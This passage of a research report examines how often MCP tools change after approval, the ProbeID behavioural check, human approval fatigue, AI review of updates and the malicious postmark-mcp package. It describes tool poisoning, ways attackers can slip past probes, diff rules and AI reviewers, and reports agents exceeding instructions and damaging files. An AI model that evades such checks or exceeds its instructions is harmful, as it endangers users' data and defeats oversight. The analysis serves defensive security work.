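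Rules may also be less effective than other forms of oversight. Yan asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some approved each action separately, some relied on a model's review, and others set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The share of unwanted actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower in the group with rules than in the group that approved each action, and 14.5 points lower than in the group that relied on a model's review.

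The main reason was that people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Participants in this group had approved, when asked, 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. They were individuals managing everyday tasks, and an administrator writing rules for a whole department may be more decisive. If the administrator forbids blind copies, a busy clerk doesn't have to decide whether to allow them, which could happen forty times a day under "ask".

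## How often approved tools change

Permission limits work the same way whether or not a tool changes, but the other three models depend on how often tools change. The case for a single approval assumes that most approved tools rarely change. But if changes are rare, re-approval would also take little work, so a low rate of change does not by itself show which of the two is better.

Three studies from 2026 measured how often tools change. The share that changed ranged from 3.3% to 54.6%, mostly because the researchers counted different things.

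### Registry entries over 89 days

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, reconstructed the history of the official MCP registry from 30 April to 28 July 2026, using copies saved by a program that checked the registry every four hours and kept a copy whenever it had changed. The 120 observations span 88.6 days, during which the registry grew from 3,510 servers to 18,966. Bharti used hashes to detect changes in each server's whole entry and, separately, in its description. A change to any field counted as a change to the entry.

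About three quarters of the servers never changed. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries and 3.3% of descriptions had changed. The monthly figure for entries was fairly steady across three separate 30-day periods, at 11.4%, 11.9% and 12.3%. By 89 days, 19.1% of entries and 6.9% of descriptions had changed, but few servers had been listed long enough to measure this well.

The 5% of servers that changed most often accounted for 61% of the changes, and 350 servers changed at least ten times each.

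New servers also change more often than old ones. Among servers that Bharti could follow from their first week to their tenth, the rate fell from 20.2 to 6.9 changes per 1,000 server-days. A company that approves servers a few months after launch can therefore expect fewer changes than one that adopts them in the first week.

Servers also seem to add tools more often than they remove them. Some publishers state in their entry's description how many tools their server offers. Bharti found 248 increases in these numbers and 17 decreases, and one server went from 8 tools to 27 in a day. An advance approval of all future actions would cover additions like these.

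### Why compounding the daily rate gives 35.8%

On a typical day, 1.47% of registry entries changed. It is tempting to turn this into a monthly figure by assuming that each server has the same chance of changing every day. The share changed after 30 days would then be

1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ ≈ 35.8%.

Bharti measured 11.9%, a third of the formula's estimate. The formula assumes that each day's changes are spread randomly across servers, so many of them affect a server that has not changed before. In the registry, the changes are mostly to the same busy servers.

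Compounding a daily change rate overstates how many servers change in a month if the same servers change repeatedly. If one server in 100 changes every day and the rest never do, the daily rate is 1%. Compounding it suggests that 26% of servers change within a month, when the true share is 1%. In Bharti's data, 15,805 changes came from only 4,652 servers.

The daily rate is still the right figure for counting changes. At 1.47% a day, 200 servers would produce about 88 changes in 30 days, concentrated on roughly 24 servers. A company that reviews every change as it arrives has to plan for about 88 reviews a month. Reviewing each changed server once a month would cut that to about 24, but until each review, agents would have to wait to use the new version or use it unreviewed.

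Bharti made a related mistake in the first version of the paper, using the 30-day share to estimate that a scanner would have to re-check about 20 descriptions a day. Counting the changes directly gave a higher figure, 38.7 a day, because the share leaves out new servers and counts a server only once even if it changes five times.

### Re-auditing the servers that changed before

Since a few servers account for most of the changes, a reviewer with little time might re-audit only those. Bharti tested this by ranking servers by their changes during the first 44 or 60 days, selecting the top 5%, and checking how many of the servers that changed later were in that group.

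The top 5% included 26% to 29% of the previously seen servers whose entries later changed in any way, but only about 20% of those whose descriptions later changed. Past changes do help predict later ones. When Bharti split the period in half, 13.8% of the servers whose descriptions changed in the first half had another description change in the second, compared with 2.8% of the rest.

Few servers have any past changes to rank them by. After 44 days, only 613 of 12,193 servers had changed their description, almost exactly the 609 that a 5% re-audit budget covers. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 servers have changed before. At Bharti's rates, about 7 of them will change next, along with about 27 of the other 950. Re-auditing all 50 catches about 7 of the 34, or 20%. A larger budget doesn't improve the ranking, because the remaining servers all have zero past changes.

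Ranking also misses servers that joined the registry after the ranking date, and these servers made up about half of those that changed their descriptions. The top 5% therefore included only 9% to 12% of all the servers whose descriptions changed.

Bharti recommends re-checking a description as soon as its hash changes, and periodically sweeping the whole registry for new servers and anything the first check missed. A monthly sweep of 19,000 entries averages about 630 checks a day.

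A company with 200 approved servers has even less reason to rank them. Software can compare all 200 with their approved versions every hour at almost no cost, so the company doesn't need to guess which will change. New servers are also less likely to be overlooked, since they have to pass the onboarding review. The company could still use past changes to decide where to assign its most experienced reviewers.

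### Changes between published versions

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) uses a single copy of the registry from August 2026, with 21,643 servers and all their published versions since September 2025. For the 8,900 servers with more than one version, Kraishan compared the description, package identifiers and hosted server addresses in each version with those in the next.

Of these 8,900 servers, 51.1% changed what they advertised at least once, and 40.6% did so silently. A change counts as silent if the server's identifiers stay the same while its meaning or destination differs. This broad definition includes every rewritten description, even one that only corrects a spelling mistake.

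A smaller group of 370 servers (4.2%) moved to a different host but kept the same registry name. Kraishan expects most of these moves to be routine migrations, but the registry gives no way to tell a migration from a takeover. The risk also depends on the client. A client that looks up the address in the registry will follow the server to its new host. A client that stored the address at approval will keep contacting the old host, which the supplier may have abandoned.

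Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day. Kraishan concludes that a typical review at installation describes a server that had already changed the same day. That would be true only if a company installed the server on its first day and the server was one of those that changed. The median is consistent with Bharti's finding that new servers are the least stable.

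### Silent changes, popularity and security

Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for patterns that suggest a weakness. Servers with a silent change had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding. For example, if 8% of the steady servers had such a finding, about 20% of the silently changed ones would.

This association does not show that the changes caused the weaknesses. Kraishan suggests that both come from immature development practices. Code size may also explain part of it, since servers with more files had more findings and the comparison did not adjust for this. When Kraishan checked a sample of the scanner's findings by hand, only 56% were real. A silent change takes little effort to detect and is a reason to look more closely at a server, but it is weak evidence that the server is unsafe.

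A project's popularity, measured by how many GitHub users had bookmarked it with a star, had almost no correlation with its number of findings. High-severity findings were most common in the second-least popular tenth of servers, at 18.6%, and least common in the most popular tenth, at 7.5%, with no steady trend between them. After adjusting for code size, age and similar traits, a server with 1,000 stars had about a fifth of the odds of one with none. But popular servers tend to have more code, which cancels out much of that advantage. Reviewers therefore shouldn't skip a check just because a tool is popular.

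The scan found no tool poisoning, meaning hidden instructions in a tool's description, in any of the 14,353 servers. This suggests that most changes are harmless, which supports approving a tool only once. But the scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 code repositories, so it had no descriptions to search for many of the servers. Finding no poisoning in 4,238 repositories is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.09%, rather than the 0.03% that Kraishan calculates from all 14,353 servers. The rate could be higher still if disguised instructions got past the scanner's four patterns.

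A test of live servers gave a very different number. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) flagged 47 of 414 internet-facing servers for tool poisoning in July. The two counts can't be compared directly because this category is much broader. It also covers servers that accept a planted tool definition and servers whose tool list changes during a session without notice. A flag does not necessarily mean an attack.

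### Changes in the tools themselves

Bharti and Kraishan measured registry entries, which can stay the same while a supplier rewrites its tools. The registry allows each server one description of up to 100 characters, and none of the 72,606 version records Kraishan collected contains a tool definition. Bharti therefore warns against treating the stable three quarters as safe to leave unchecked.

For *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 9,273 versions of 515 servers published as JavaScript packages and compared the tool definitions in each server's first and latest versions. By the latest version, suppliers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed or replaced another 22.1%, or 54.6% in total. Rewritten tool descriptions were the most common change, followed by new tools.

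Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) counted changes from one release to the next, so their paper, *SchemaCaps*, is a better basis for estimating a company's workload. They installed 604 releases of 39 server packages from January 2025 to September 2026 and retrieved each one's tool list. Between successive releases, 2,004 existing tools changed, 1,197 of them in their input format and the other 807 only in their description or title. Suppliers also added 907 tools.

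The rate depended heavily on the supplier. The official reference servers averaged about one changed tool for every three releases, while the popular third-party servers averaged more than eight per release. Some of these changes were nearly identical, though. One server for automating mobile devices added two arguments to 37 tools, and a reviewer could probably assess those changes together.

Few changes gave an agent important new powers. Ameur and colleagues found that 580 of the 1,197 changed input formats still accepted every old call. At least 76 of these 580 added or widened an argument that determines what a tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs. One release of Desktop Commander, a server that can run commands on a computer, still accepted every old call but let the agent choose which program interprets a command. A company's rules for one interpreter might not work for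 another.

Ameur and colleagues propose requiring re-approval only when a tool's new input format might allow something the approved one did not. On their data, this would require 645 reviews of existing tools, compared with 2,004 if every changed definition needed one. The rule does not cover descriptions, where an attacker would put hidden instructions, so a company that uses it needs a separate check for changed descriptions.

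### What updates do to an agent's work

A non-malicious update can also make an agent worse at its job. Liu and colleagues tested this with 201 tasks on 123 servers. Another model altered the servers' code over five rounds, imitating the kinds of change found in real packages, such as new tools, extra parameters and reworded descriptions. A judge model then scored from 1 to 10 how well each agent completed its tasks.

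| Model | Original servers | After five rounds of changes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.93 | +2.3% |

Newer models have since replaced these. The small drop for Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that some models cope much better than others. The weakest models' scores barely changed because they were already low.

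One task was to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. The ticket tool originally accepted city names. An update kept this option but added a note to the tool's description that the agent could look up station codes with another tool. The agent did so, searched between only two stations, and missed the other trains. The supplier's change was a reasonable clarification, and a reviewer looking for malicious instructions would have approved it.

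Adding tools and rewriting their descriptions caused some of the largest drops, while removing tools made little difference. These estimates are rough because several changes often affected the same task, and Liu and colleagues divided the effect equally among those changes.

Liu and colleagues also ran 86 tasks on 50 older versions of real servers. GPT-5.4 scored 6.63 on the older versions and 7.56 on the current ones, and the two Claude models also did worse on the older versions. The agents therefore did better after the updates. The result shows that a task built around one version can go badly on another, which is a narrower point than the researchers' conclusion that real updates cause the same problem.

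That narrower point still matters because a company's instructions and tests fit the tools it approved. Before accepting a new version of the email tool, the accounts department could rerun a few ordinary invoice tasks. This would catch some unintentional mistakes that a security review misses.

### Why the figures differ

Kraishan's 51.1% is far higher than Bharti's 11.9%, but it leaves out servers with only one version. Those servers cannot have changed their entries, because the Model Context Protocol registry requires a new version for every edit. API Evangelist (2026) found that 59.5% of registered servers had published only one version, close to the 59% in Kraishan's data.

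The 4,547 servers that changed make up 21% of the registry when single-version servers are included. Bharti found 19.1% over 89 days, so the two studies largely agree when they use the same denominator. They still compare different fields and cover different periods, with Kraishan's spanning up to eleven months.

| What the researchers compared | Period | Share that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Registry descriptions, all servers | 30 days | 3.3% |
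| Registry entries, all servers | 30 days | 11.9% |
| Registry entries, all servers | 89 days | 19.1% |
| Advertised details, all servers (recalculated) | Up to 11 months | 21% |
| Advertised details, servers with several versions | Up to 11 months | 51.1% |
| Original tools of 515 packaged servers | First version to latest | 54.6% |

The last figure is high for other reasons. It counts tools rather than servers, and the servers averaged 18 versions each, which gave suppliers many chances to change something. It also measures the definitions that reach the model. The first and latest versions may be weeks or years apart, so converting 54.6% into a monthly rate would require the release dates.

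### An estimate for 200 approved servers

The registry studies provide a first estimate of how many approved servers will change in a month. If a company has approved 200 servers and they behave like the registry as a whole, about 24 of their entries will change, including 7 with a new description. About one server will list a different address, based on Wang and colleagues' finding that 6 of their 1,000 registry entries did so between October and November.

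The data from Ameur and colleagues are more useful to the company, which needs to know how often tool definitions change. Their sample contains 26 official packages and 13 popular third-party ones. Dividing the number of changed tools by the number of packages and by the 21 months of the study gives about 0.2 changed tools per package per month for official packages and 6.9 for third-party ones.

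| Mix of 200 servers | Changed tool definitions per month |
|---|---|
| All like the official reference servers | 40 |
| 180 like the official ones, 20 like the popular third-party ones | 175 |
| All like the popular third-party servers | 1,400 |

The range is wide, and the true rates in these two groups are probably higher. Some packages did not exist for the full 21 months, and Ameur and colleagues sampled at most 20 releases of each, so a tool that changed several times between two sampled releases counts only once. The rates also exclude newly added tools.

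The estimate of 24 changed entries has a narrower margin of error, and chance alone would usually keep it between about 15 and 33. The bigger problem is that it may not represent the tools a company would approve, because the registry is full of little-used projects, half of them with no more than one star on GitHub. A company's suppliers may release updates far more often, which would raise the figure, or the company may choose mature tools from cautious suppliers, which would lower it.

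The package sample contains real tool definitions, but it covers only 13 third-party packages, chosen for their popularity, and no hosted servers. A company that pins its local packages would also get these changes only when it upgrades. If it upgrades once a quarter, a reviewer can compare the approved version directly with the new one and skip the versions in between, which isn't possible with hosted servers.

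Neither estimate includes changes in a tool's behaviour that leave its definition unchanged. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports such changes in 7 of 59 tools over eleven weeks, even though their version numbers stayed the same.

Some hosted servers will also stop responding. In Wang and colleagues' sample, the number of unreachable servers rose from 40 to 119 in a month, although a failure at one host accounted for 47 of these. Liu and colleagues found that availability on the hosting platform Smithery fell from 72.7% to 52.0% over twelve weeks. Padilla found that 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one scan were gone three days later. Many of these were probably short-lived projects that no company would approve. If a company did approve one, it should withdraw the approval once the supplier abandons the address.

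I would therefore use the 24 entries only as a sign that changes will occur every month, and base the budget for review time on the company's own data. The company can save the tool definitions of all 200 servers today, compare them daily for a month without blocking anything, and count the differences. This takes little work and removes the need to assume that the company's tools resemble someone else's sample, which is the most doubtful assumption in the estimate.

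A company with many tools cannot expect all of them to stay the same for months, although a particular tool may well do so. The numbers are already good enough to reject any case for a single approval that assumes otherwise. At the registry's rate, a company with only ten servers would have a 72% chance of at least one changed entry in a month, if servers changed independently. Re-approval would add almost no work for servers that rarely change. Servers that change often would need many more reviews, but their original approvals also go out of date fastest.

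## Whether reviewers can see a change and judge it

Reviewing more changes protects a company only if reviewers can see what changed and can tell a harmful change from a harmless one.

Many clients don't alert anyone when a tool's definition changes, although this should be the easiest kind of change to see because the client receives the new text. In September 2026, Ameur and colleagues examined what eight programs do when an approved tool's input format widens. None of the six whose behaviour they could determine asked for a new approval, and the documentation of the other two describes no such check. The editor VS Code identifies a tool by its name, so the approval still applies after the change. The scanner mcp-scan hashes only the description, so it gave no warning when only the input format widened. Comparing complete definitions, as ChatGPT's snapshots do, would detect these changes.

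It would not reveal a change in the tool's behaviour. To see that, somebody has to compare what the tool does now with what it did at approval.

### How ProbeID compares a tool with its approved version

Chen and colleagues designed ProbeID for this purpose. At approval, the company sends the tool a large set of test inputs, called probes, and stores the answers. Later it resends a secret random sample of the probes and measures how much the new answers differ from the stored ones. If the difference is too large, the agent can't use the tool until someone has looked into it. ProbeID always compares the tool with the version the company approved, whereas SHIELD learns a new baseline in every session.

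Suppose the accounts department uses an outside tool to look up bills. A program generates valid requests from the tool's input format, including requests with extreme values and requests with and without the optional fields. Before comparing two answers, it removes twelve fields that normally vary, such as timestamps and request numbers, puts the remaining fields in a standard order, and rounds decimals to six places.

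Two single values have a distance of 0 if they are equal and 1 if they are not. The distance between two records is the average distance across all fields that appear in either one, and a field missing from one record counts as 1. If a bill has four fields and only the amount has changed, the distance is 0.25. Lists work the same way, position by position.

ProbeID calculates this distance separately for the tool's output, its status code (success or failure) and any observed change to stored data. It then combines the three:

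*d* = 1 − (1 − *d*_output)(1 − *d*_status)(1 − *d*_state).

When only the amount changes, *d* = 1 − 0.75 × 1 × 1 = 0.25. Averaging the three factors instead of multiplying them would have reduced the difference to 0.08. The tool's overall distance is the mean of *d* over all probes in the sample.

An honest tool may also answer the same question differently from one call to the next. The company therefore measures the distance between the tool's own answers to repeated questions at approval. It sets the threshold for refusing the tool at this distance plus an allowance for chance, which shrinks as the sample grows.

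### How many probes are enough

ProbeID can also pick out the approved tool from a group of impostors that have copied its description. It chooses the candidate whose answers are closest to the stored ones. Chen and colleagues prove that this choice is correct with probability at least 1 − δ if

*m* > (2/γ²) log(2(*n* + *k*)/δ).

Here *m* is the number of probes sent to each candidate, *n* is the number of tools originally in the registry, and *k* is the number of impostors added to it, so there are at most *n* + *k* candidates. The logarithm is natural, and δ is the chance of a wrong choice that the company will accept. The margin, γ, is the smallest amount by which any wrong candidate's expected distance from the stored answers exceeds the genuine tool's.

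With a margin of 0.5, nine candidates and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is

(2/0.25) × log(18/0.05) = 8 × 5.886 ≈ 47.1,

so 48 probes are enough. Sending them to all nine candidates takes 432 calls.

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far the average of a random sample is likely to be from its true value. For one candidate, the chance of an error of γ/2 or more is at most 2*e*^(−*m*γ²/2). The chance that any of the *n* + *k* candidates has such an error is therefore at most 2(*n* + *k*)*e*^(−*m*γ²/2), and requiring that to be at most δ gives the bound. If every average is off by less than half the margin, the genuine tool must come out closest.

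A company checking an approved tool normally has only one candidate, the server at the approved address. Setting *n* + *k* to 1 then gives the number of probes that will expose a changed tool with probability at least 1 − δ.

| Margin γ | Probes for one candidate | Probes per candidate for nine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 48 |
| 0.25 | 119 | 189 |
| 0.05 | 2,952 | 4,709 |

Extra candidates add little work, but halving the margin quadruples it. Small margins are realistic. A tool has a margin of 0.05 if it gives a completely false answer to one request in twenty, or if it falsifies one field out of twenty in every answer. Chen and colleagues tested the first kind of change on 22 locally installed tools, using all 512 stored probes for each, and it went undetected on 14.

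A stricter rule, added after these results were seen, caught those changes too. But it also refused every legitimate update tested that altered any answers, including one that only added a field. Even the original rule refused all 16 tools whose error messages had been reworded. A refusal from ProbeID therefore means the tool answers differently, and a person still has to find out why.

The bound also requires that the probes be random, that each answer be independent of earlier calls, and that the stored answers come from an honest tool. If the supplier was already cheating at approval, ProbeID will accept the cheating as normal.

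### Eleven weeks of real tools

To see how often behaviour changes in practice, Chen and colleagues repeated the same probes eleven times over eleven weeks on 59 tools from 16 published servers. They kept every server at its recorded version, but seven tools still changed by more than their normal variation.

Three of the seven were weather tools, whose answers are supposed to change. Another three changed after the researchers reinstalled the same versions of the tools' servers. Those servers relied on a validation library without specifying its exact version, and their error messages came back in a different form. The last tool recommends pages of Amazon's cloud documentation. The distance between its answers and the original ones rose from 0.10 after one day to the maximum of 1.00 by day 55, while two other tools on the same server didn't change.

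None of this was evidence of an attack. The census shows that pinning a tool's version does not stop its behaviour from changing, but it covered only a small sample of read-only tools, and the weather tools would be false alarms for a reviewer. ProbeID would also have missed some of the changes under a realistic limit on probes. When Chen and colleagues applied a limit of 32 probes per tool to the last round, the check refused three of the seven changed tools and accepted the other four. Three of those four had only one stored probe each, too few for the rule to refuse anything.

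### Sixteen tasks with altered servers

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the check protects an agent. They selected 16 tasks that use servers for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing, and replaced these servers with altered copies that had identical tool definitions but returned some wrong values. They also sent each of the agent's calls to the original server to find the wrong values.

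Without ProbeID, 93 of the 1,476 checkable calls returned a wrong value, and 15 of the 16 tasks received at least one. With ProbeID, 20 of 1,159 calls returned a wrong value, affecting 9 tasks. ProbeID blocked another 102 calls and raised no false alarms in 269 checks of the honest servers. The benchmark scored every task as a success in all of these conditions, so a company that judged the agent by completed tasks would not have noticed the wrong values.

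All the remaining errors came from two tools. One calculates the determinant of a matrix that the agent has stored, but the probes used matrices that didn't exist, so the unaltered and altered servers both returned a message that the matrix couldn't be found. The other converts units in batches, and the program could generate only seven different probes for it, none of which used an altered conversion. More probes of the same sort would not have helped. An engineer who knew the tools could have fixed the first problem by storing a matrix before running the probe.

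Each check took about 500 calls on average. It needed far fewer when any difference between two answers, even one wrong field, counted as a full mismatch instead of a fraction of one. With 32 probes per tool, this version left 8 tasks affected and used 8,412 probe calls, compared with 126,428 for the original. The researchers chose these settings after seeing earlier results, and the simpler comparison works poorly on tools whose answers naturally vary.

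### Why silent copying passes

ProbeID, like SHIELD, fails to detect a provider that copies every invoice and then answers normally, because the provider's distance from the approved version is zero. The margin is also zero, so no number of probes is enough to detect the change. Chen and colleagues list such hidden side effects among ProbeID's limits.

Testing an email tool is awkward because each probe is a real call, so hundreds of probes would send hundreds of emails. Chen and colleagues recommend limiting probes to read-only calls or to a separate test copy of the tool. A hosted provider may not offer a test copy, and one that does could leave it unchanged while altering the version that customers use.

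The sample of probes has to stay secret for a similar reason. If a tool answers correctly on a fraction ρ of inputs, the chance that *m* random probes include no false answer is ρ^*m*. For a tool that answers correctly nine times in ten, that is about 3% with 32 probes. But an attacker who knows the probes can make the tool answer all of them correctly and give false answers to other inputs. A hosted provider sees every probe it receives, so the company has to replace the stored probes from time to time.

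### People who approve prompts all day

Once a change is visible, someone has to decide whether to accept it. Some of the best data on such decisions comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask its user for permission before running a command. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). High approval rates don't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe. Users do reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, although a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

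Anthropic also ran a test in which the right answer was known. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people rather than tracking the same people as they tired.

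The testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the result in support of a product that replaces the prompts with an automated check. But the catch rate was so low that people who caught three times as many dangerous commands would still have approved most of them.

In *Tuning out security warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) followed the same users over time and found that they heeded permission warnings much less after three weeks. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of research on security warnings, describes a study in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 after three exposures. According to *The Fog of Warnings*, people who have got used to ordinary notifications also pay less attention to security warnings, even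 when they can consciously tell the two apart.

Many people eventually turn the prompts off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported cases of agents damaging files. In 80 the user had approved everything in advance, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do (some cases fell into both groups). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the user is approving whatever the script contains. Similarly, a prompt that asks a clerk to allow "send_email" doesn't show whether the supplier has just rewritten the tool's description.

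### Administrators and developers who read diffs

These results apply fairly directly to a host that asks its users to re-approve a changed tool, but less well to an administrator who reads a diff. At the rates estimated earlier, an administrator responsible for 200 servers might see a few changes a day, rather than dozens in a session. Reviewing them is part of the job, and the diff shows the old and new text side by side. Such a person would very likely catch more than 13.6% of plainly harmful changes. But nearly all the changes will be harmless, so the administrator also learns from experience that approving is safe.

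The closest evidence on skilled reviewers comes from Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*. They studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten code changes written by AI agents for open-source projects. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Most of the other reviews were comments without a decision. Comments on specific lines also fell, from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth.

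This could be fatigue or a reasonable response to better code, since all the agents received updates during the study. Yu, Jia and colleagues lean towards fatigue because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better code would also need fewer comments. Approvals of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. The study didn't measure how many faults they missed, so it shows less visible scrutiny but can't show whether their decisions got worse.

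Developers often don't read package updates. In *Trusting code in the wild*, Hamer, Imtiaz and colleagues (2024) surveyed 285 developers who use the programming language Rust. Only 24% said they always or often review the code before adding or updating a package. In written answers, 44 said they skim the changes or read the supplier's summary, and 28 said they look harder at a new package than at an update to one they already use, which helps an attacker who waits until after approval. Asked to explain their habits, 32 said their project or the package didn't need a review, 32 said they trusted the Rust community and its tools to keep packages safe, and 29 said reviewing every change was too hard because each package brings in others.

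*Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026) studied nf-core, a community that maintains software for scientific data analysis. Developers there accepted 98.5% of the updates proposed by the automated tool Renovate, half of them within about ten hours, and 72% of those proposed by Dependabot, a competing tool. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (2022) found that more than 90% of the developers surveyed considered Dependabot helpful for keeping packages up to date. However, some treated its proposals only as notifications, and one described installing all the waiting updates in a single batch. Neither source measured how carefully developers read the code.

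None of these studies gave administrators a set of changed tool definitions that included a known harmful one. A company can run that test itself by slipping a few invented harmful changes into the review queue each quarter and counting how many the reviewers catch.

### Fewer alerts and automatic acceptance

The usual response to approval fatigue is to ask people for approval less often. Ameur and colleagues propose requiring re-approval only when a tool's input format widens, which would remove about two thirds of the reviews of existing tools. But an attacker who knows the rule can change a tool's behaviour while narrowing its input format, and the client will accept the update without review.

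Another option is to make the important alerts stand out. In the experiments by Vance and colleagues, people still heeded warnings at a high rate after three weeks if the warnings kept changing in appearance. *The Fog of Warnings* reports that security warnings also hold attention better if they look or work differently from ordinary notifications. A company could put any change that adds a recipient or a destination on a separate screen and require the reviewer to type a reason for accepting it. The warning studies tested ordinary users, so we can only guess whether this would help administrators.

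Reviewers also need a way to rank the alerts. Half of the developers surveyed by Hamer and colleagues said a contributor's reputation often affects how carefully they review. Reputation is little help against a stolen account, because the attacker publishes under the trusted name. A more useful signal may be whether a second person checked the code before release. *Are your dependencies code reviewed?* (2022) measures this automatically for each update.

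Automatic acceptance needs a rule for what counts as harmless. The size of a change is a bad rule, because a harmful change can be one line long and a legitimate new feature may take hundreds. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) tested a program that accepts an update if the new file is similar enough to the approved one. With a loose threshold, the program accepted all 40 legitimate updates but blocked only one of three malicious ones. With a strict threshold, it blocked all three malicious updates but also 22 of the 40 legitimate ones, including every one that added a feature.

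Software also should not learn what to approve from a person's past approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permission requests, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and deadlines rather than a real preference. A system trained on them would keep repeating decisions that people made when tired or rushed.

Waiting a few days before installing a new package avoids the problem because the reviewer doesn't have to judge the change. People also use simple rules more than detailed ones. Tanaka and colleagues found that 97.2% of the project configurations that kept Dependabot's waiting period set one general delay, while fewer than 10% used any of the separate settings for larger and smaller updates. A company that designs an elaborate ranking of changes should expect most of its staff to keep the default settings.

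### AI review of the difference

AI models don't get bored, and several tests suggest they are good at reading changes. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Detection of Malicious Package Updates in npm*, Wyss, Tassio and colleagues gave models only the new code in each JavaScript package update, after removing repeated and irrelevant text, which shortened the input by 95.4% on average. The best model flagged all 209 malicious samples and only 8 of 2,000 typical updates (0.4%). At that rate, a reviewer with 88 changes a month would see about one false alarm every three months. Half of the updates took less than 12 seconds each.

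Only 46 of the 209 samples were real malicious updates. The other 163 were copies of well-known packages with malware added, which may be easier to recognize. All the samples were attacks that somebody had already discovered. When Wyss and colleagues disguised malicious code to confuse the models, the models missed some of it.

The tests in *Beyond Prompt Injection* had a similar result. A Cisco scanner running GLM-5.3-Flash rejected 98.3% of malicious updates on average when the code was readable, but disguised code still got past AI review. Another scanner, SkillSpector, blocked disguised attacks but also rejected all 20 legitimate updates whose developers had protected their code in the same way. A company could refuse any code it can't read, if it is willing to give up suppliers that hide theirs.

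Anthropic's automated check did much better than its human testers on the same dangerous commands, blocking 89% of them. It stopped 800 commands that the testers had approved and allowed only 6 that they had stopped. On real work, an earlier version blocked just 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents used by Anthropic's employees, but it missed 17% of 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

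Microsoft's classifiers have the same difficulty. A model that reviews tool updates would have it too, unless someone gave it a written description of what the accounts department allows.

Using a model to review changed tool descriptions would also lose one of the protections in Anthropic's design. The check on Claude Code's actions reads the user's messages and the proposed command, but not the text that tools return, so instructions planted in that text can't influence it directly. A model reviewing a changed description has to read text from the supplier, which a malicious supplier can write to influence both the reviewing model and the agent. If the tool is hosted, the reviewing model also has no code to inspect.

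## What happened when trusted tools and suppliers were compromised

When reviewers miss a harmful change, the damage depends on how soon someone stops it and what the tool can reach in the meantime. Five incidents from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of both. Nobody has rerun these attacks with other controls in place, so all statements below about how any of the four models would have worked are inferences from the published facts.

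### The fake Postmark package

In September 2025 a developer with no connection to the email company Postmark published an MCP server called postmark-mcp on npm, the main catalogue of JavaScript packages. According to the security company Koi, he copied the code from Postmark's own public repository, and for fifteen versions the package only sent email. Version 1.0.16 added one line that secretly copied every outgoing message to an address at a website the developer ran.

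Koi's scanning software flagged the new version, and its researchers found the line. They contacted the developer, who deleted the package from npm without replying. This prevented new installations, but The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third party* points out that anyone who had already installed the package still had to remove it.

ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload of postmark-mcp to 15 September and the harmful version to 17 September. A public database of malicious packages listed it on 26 September, nine days after the harmful release, according to OSV's *Malicious code in postmark-mcp (npm)* (2025).

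If ThaiCERT is right, the fifteen clean versions lasted two days, whereas in the usual account users come to trust a tool over months before it turns harmful. The download figures also suggest a short history, since Paubox's total of 1,643 downloads before removal is about eight days' worth at the 1,500 a week that Koi reports. Most users therefore probably installed the package after it had turned harmful. For them it was not a rug pull, because the first version they ran was already copying their email.

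The amount of stolen email is much less certain than the number of downloads. Koi assumed that 20% of a week's downloads were in active use, that each represented one organization, and that each organization sent 10 to 50 emails a day. That gives 300 organizations and 3,000 to 15,000 copied emails a day, which Koi presents as a guess. The number of organizations could be lower, because one developer, or one automated system that copies everything on npm, can account for several downloads. With 30 organizations, the range would be 300 to 1,500 emails a day. Koi sells a product that blocks such packages, and it names no victim in its report.

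An onboarding review would very likely have stopped this attack. Postmark's *Security Alert* states that Postmark had never published its MCP server on npm, so a reviewer who asked the company or looked for the package in Postmark's documentation would have found that it was an impostor. Reading the code would have been less reliable, because any version before 1.0.16 would have passed.

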